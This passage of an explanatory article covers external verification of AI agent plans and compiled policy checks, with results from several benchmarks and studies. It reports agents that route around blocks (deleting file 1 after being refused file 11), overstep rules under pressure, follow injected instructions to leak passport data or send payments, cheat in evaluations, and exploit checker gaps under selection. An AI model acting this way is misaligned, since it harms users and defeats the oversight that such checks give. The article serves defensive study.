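| The constraints match what the person asked for | The traveller said 14:00, but the code has 15:00 |
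| The model matches the world | The walk from A to B takes 25 minutes instead of 15 |
| Every harm that matters would break a constraint | B has steep stairs the traveller can't climb, and no constraint covers stairs |
| The agent carries out this plan | The agent books C before B |

If the agent follows the plan, the world responds as the model predicts, and the constraints both match the request and rule out the harm, then a plan that passes the check will meet the request without causing that harm. Passing the check is not evidence that any of these four conditions holds.

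### A case of each failure

**A misstated request.** Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used Z3 to check an airline agent's actions against the company's policy. They worked with τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written rules. One automatic translation of the policy allowed a cancellation if the customer had booked within the last 24 hours. With $h$ for the hours since booking and $a$ for "cancellation allowed", that is

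$$h \le 24 \Rightarrow a.$$

For a booking made 30 hours ago, this formula doesn't determine $a$. The solver can set it to true without a contradiction, so the cancellation goes through. The translation also needed the reverse rule, that a cancellation is allowed only within 24 hours or on some other listed ground. Human readers infer this rule, so policies often leave it out.

A check can apply its rule correctly and still allow an action the user didn't request if its data is wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a program that blocks an agent from deleting a file unless the user has named it. In one run, the program refused to let the agent delete file 11, and the agent deleted file 1 instead. The user hadn't asked for that, but the request contained a 1 as a list number, and the program treated it as the file's name.

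Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case. The instructions for some security exercises told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. A checker that relied on the same instructions could have approved the attack as part of the exercise. Anthropic found that its models also tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real.

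An agent can cause harm that its policy doesn't forbid. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, a user asked an AI travel agent to email someone. An attacker had planted instructions in text that the agent read, and the agent sent the user's passport and credit-card numbers to the address the user had named. The policy only forbade sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named, so the email broke no rule.

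An agent may depart from its plan even after the plan has been verified. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a program to verify each plan before the agent acted. With GPT-5.4 mini, 65 of 68 plans for airline tasks passed. But when the researchers switched off the part of the system that monitors each action, the agent broke a rule in 20% of the tasks, compared with 26% without plan verification.

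An agent may also break a rule deliberately. In *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) asked an agent for an urgent trip to Tokyo, arriving by 09:00, and forbade air travel. When the agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight "as an exception". Across such conflicts, GPT-4o's average score for keeping to the rules fell from 0.71 under low pressure to 0.55 under high pressure. Having it review its own plan first didn't help. The models tested are older, and refusal was the only acceptable answer in these tasks.

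### What an overseer gains from an external check

An external check is useful to an overseer mainly because its result doesn't have to depend on the agent's honesty. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved some deception as well as overreach. Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the worst one, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

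A customer's lie can't change the result of a rule that checks a database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, give the example of a τ²-bench customer who lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts when a rule looked up the booking, and in at most one of 16 without the rule.

A solver check can easily lose this independence. In Winston and colleagues' system, GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the values that Z3 then checks, so a false claim in the conversation could reach the solver as a fact. Yu and colleagues' program takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's statements.

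An overseer can also repeat and audit the check, because a fixed rule gives the same result on the same input. This means a new rule can be tested on old records. Yu and colleagues tested a rule based on a phone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. Their compiler had turned the instruction into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they should be sent. On recorded conversations, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, so the researchers found the error before it affected any live task.

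Finally, the check can come before the action, and checking a whole plan in advance can catch faults that checking single actions can't. For example, one of He and colleagues' rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The agent has done nothing wrong when it writes the file, so only a check of the later steps can show that the plan leaves out the reading. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* that rules for single tools can't deal with security risks that arise when an agent chains several permitted tools. For instance, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to send email after reading the file.

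### Turning company policy into checks

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes an early system that turns company policy documents into code that checks an agent's actions before it uses a tool. Most later systems work similarly. A language model drafts the rules, people or programs review them, and another program applies them to each action the agent proposes.

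The table compares three such systems on τ²-bench. A "change" is an action that alters a record, such as cancelling a booking.

| System and task | Violations without the check | With the check | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues, airline | About half of changes | 29% of changes | The benchmark's expected actions |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% of changes | 2.6% of changes | Separate hand-written rules |
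| Yu and colleagues, shop | 30.8% of changes | 6.9% of changes | Separate hand-written rules |
| He and colleagues, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% of tasks | 0% of tasks | The system's encoded rules |

The zero in the last row applies only to the rules as encoded. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others that were missing, so the first version would have let some violations through.

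Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring violations with a separate set of rules, but the two sets shared at least one mistake. The airline's policy lets customers with the cheapest tickets change cabin if they keep their flights, and both sets treated this as a violation. As a result, all 228 refusals that the compiled rules would have made on recorded airline runs also counted as violations under the separate rules, although some of those refusals were wrong. The 66.3% also depends on requiring the customer to confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8%.

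An agent could reduce its violations by doing less. In the airline test, Yu and colleagues' agent made 353 changes without the check and 116 with it, but the share of tasks it completed without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. In the shop test, it made almost as many changes with the check as without it, so doing less doesn't explain the improvement there.

Most of the remaining violations came from missing rules. In the shop, 40 violations got through, and 21 of them concerned two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Yu and colleagues also quote results for *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that a program enforces while an agent works. AgentSpec rules that a model wrote for embodied agents, such as robots, had 95.6% precision but only 71.0% recall, so misses were much more common than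 false alarms.

Many drafted rules were also unworkable. Yu and colleagues' compiler had to repair or reject 37% of the drafted rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in, so the agent could never have used any of them. In a test without these repairs, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules were unusable. The compiler found such defects without a solver, by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs.

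A solver can look for subtler conflicts. *MANTRA* (2026) describes a system that translates the written checks and a description of the tools into formulas, then has Z3 search for a sequence of actions on which the two disagree. Like the comparison of two formalisations, this search can't find an error that the two share.

### False alarms and unfinished work

Reddy and colleagues audited five airline rules one by one. They counted blocking an action as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include that action.

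| Rule | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Respect the limits on the cheapest tickets | 18 | 15 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Four of these rules, excluding the one on the cheapest tickets, raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation rule. An overseer needs results for each rule, because the overall figure would have hidden a baggage rule that was wrong 95% of the time. Reddy and colleagues also let an action through if a rule crashes, which avoids false alarms but means the agent can't tell a crashed rule from a passed check.

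Blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted way to finish. In one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same rules and failed all five attempts. He and colleagues' system deals with this by showing the agent the remaining steps of the verified plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 64% for the model without any check. On long tasks with files and documents, the system completed only 18.6%, while the unchecked model completed 30.2%. But the unchecked model broke a rule in most of the long tasks it completed, and it completed only 11.6% of them all without a violation.

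The checks can also block much more legitimate work. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in text the agent reads. They wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The central rule was usually that an agent may act only on a recipient, file or address the user has named, with an exception for payees already in a bank account's history.

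| Setting | Successful attacks, without → with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office files and email | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The rules made the agent nearly useless on Slack because ordinary tasks there often require it to learn whom to contact from other messages. A rule that forbids acting on names found in text blocks these tasks along with attacks. The differences for banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance.

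Extra checks add little where tools already enforce the rules. Reddy and colleagues tested their checks on shop tasks whose tools block most forbidden actions, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The simplest way to enforce a rule may therefore be to build it into the booking or payment tool.

### How far guarantees can reach

Researchers disagree about how much such checks can guarantee. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group proposed LLM-Modulo, argues that language models are good at suggesting plans but unreliable at verifying them, so external programs should decide whether to accept a plan. His argument is about the models' competence and doesn't depend on a theory of harm. He claims only that an accepted plan meets the stated constraints.

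Dalrymple and colleagues aim for much more in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee made up of three parts: a world model describing how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee applies to the AI system rather than to a single plan, so the verifier must also rule out departures from the plan or give a probability for them.

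The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution. If the walk from A to B can take 15 to 25 minutes, a cautious checker would use 25 and reject the plan A, B, C, even on days when the walk takes 15.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification or the world model well enough. Opening hours for a trip can be listed, but nobody has a list of everything that counts as harm. Yu and colleagues' compiler missed two clauses even in a shop's written returns policy. Modeling the physical and social world is harder still. Proving that a system's advice on chemistry never contributes to a poisoning would require a model of what people do with the advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research aims but acknowledges that sound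 abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

One reply is that agents could learn the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that an agent improves through experience and that a program can also analyse formally, and cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. Learning would help with wrong data, but the error measured in familiar situations may differ in new ones, and a better model doesn't determine which outcomes are harmful.

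The more convincing reply is to make a narrower claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself says that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Reddy and colleagues limit their claim to rules that a program can check from the current records and the proposed action. The results above show that checks prevent many violations in domains with such rules, but not that anyone could write a comparable specification for a general-purpose agent with open internet access.

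Still, a narrow rule can prevent a broad class of harm if it applies at the right point. A rule that no connection may leave a test network doesn't need to define harm, and Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Someone still has to test that the network is closed, because that assumption was false in those incidents.

### When plans are selected for passing

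A checker with a gap may work well for years if planners rarely hit the gap by chance. The checker becomes much less reliable once someone trains or selects planners to pass it.

If the checker for the four-sight example doesn't test the length of visits, a planner can cut the visit to A from 90 minutes to 75. The visitor then reaches B at 10:50, C at 12:10 and D at 14:00, its last entry time, and is back at the hotel at 15:00. This plan passes with a score of 32, while the best plan that respects the visit lengths scores 27.

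Now suppose a model writes such a plan in 1% of its drafts, a workable plan in 50%, and a plan that fails the check in the rest. If the system uses one draft per trip, about 2% of the plans that pass exploit the gap. If it writes 100 drafts and keeps the passing one with the highest score, the chance that at least one exploits the gap is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and that draft wins, because it has the highest score. The checker and the model are the same in both cases. Training that rewards high-scoring plans for passing would go further and make such drafts more common. The trained model in an earlier section overstepped the distance limit because its training didn't penalise that, and a gap in a checker has the same effect on any model whose reward depends on it.

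An agent can also find gaps in a checker during a task, without training on it. The agent that deleted file 1 did so after the program blocked it from deleting file 11. The weaker model in Sarkar's experiment often edited its constraints until an impossible problem had a solution.

Evaluations of newer models show similar behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute measured how often models cheated in its tests by going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder, every frontier model the institute tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. A test that checks only whether the agent found a hidden piece of text would pass such a run.

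Rates of such behaviour vary between models. In a simulated security exercise that Anthropic built to recreate parts of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither set of results shows that training against a checker caused the behaviour. Anthropic looked for such a cause in its own case and found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on.

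An overseer can keep a second set of checks out of training and selection and use it only for measurement, much as Yu and colleagues measured violations with rules that their program didn't enforce. People can also inspect a sample of the plans that pass, especially those with unusually high scores. For trips, a solver's proven maximum score can also reveal a problem. If the maximum is 27, a passing plan that scores 32 shows that the checker and the solver are using different constraints.

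### Which agent tasks resemble trips

Three features make trips unusually easy to check. The sights, hotels and flights are on lists, so a program can detect an invented one. Most of the limits are numbers, such as times and prices, which a program can compare without judgement. And an itinerary is a draft until someone pays, so a false alarm usually leads only to another attempt. Other tasks have these features to different degrees.

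| Task | Listed entities | Numerical or recorded limits | Draft or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Yes | Times, prices, opening hours | Freely revisable until payment |
| Cancellations and refunds | Yes | Fare, booking time, insurance | Can be a draft, but may be final once done |
| Bank transfers | Payees and accounts | Amount and payee, but not purpose | Can be a draft, but the money may be hard to recover |
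| Changing files | Yes | File names and permissions, but not whether anyone needs the file | Reversible with a backup |
| Sending messages | Addressees only | Few | Can be a draft, but others may read it at once |
| Security testing on an open network | No | Few | Effects may be immediate and permanent |

Bank transfers can look easier to check than they are. Yu and colleagues' rules blocked every call that carried the attacker's account or password, in all 183 test cases where the agent with the smaller model tried one. But the rules allowed payments to anyone in the account's history. In a task where the user had only asked a question, an agent built on Llama 3.3 followed an attacker's instructions and sent four payments of $10,000 to known payees. The records contain the amount and the payee, but checking whether the user wanted the payment requires looking at what they said.

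A program can't fully check even a flight booking. *PROBE* (2026) uses a simulated booking service with 20 rules. A program can test 16 of them directly, but the other four need judgement, at least at first. One of those four is whether the customer has explicitly confirmed a change, and agents in Yu and colleagues' tests broke that rule most often.

For tasks lower in the table, it makes sense to let the agent draft freely and check its work just before the step that nobody can undo. Before an email goes out, a program can check whether the user gave the address for this message, and a person can read the message. The program would have passed the email with the passport and card numbers, but the person could have stopped it.
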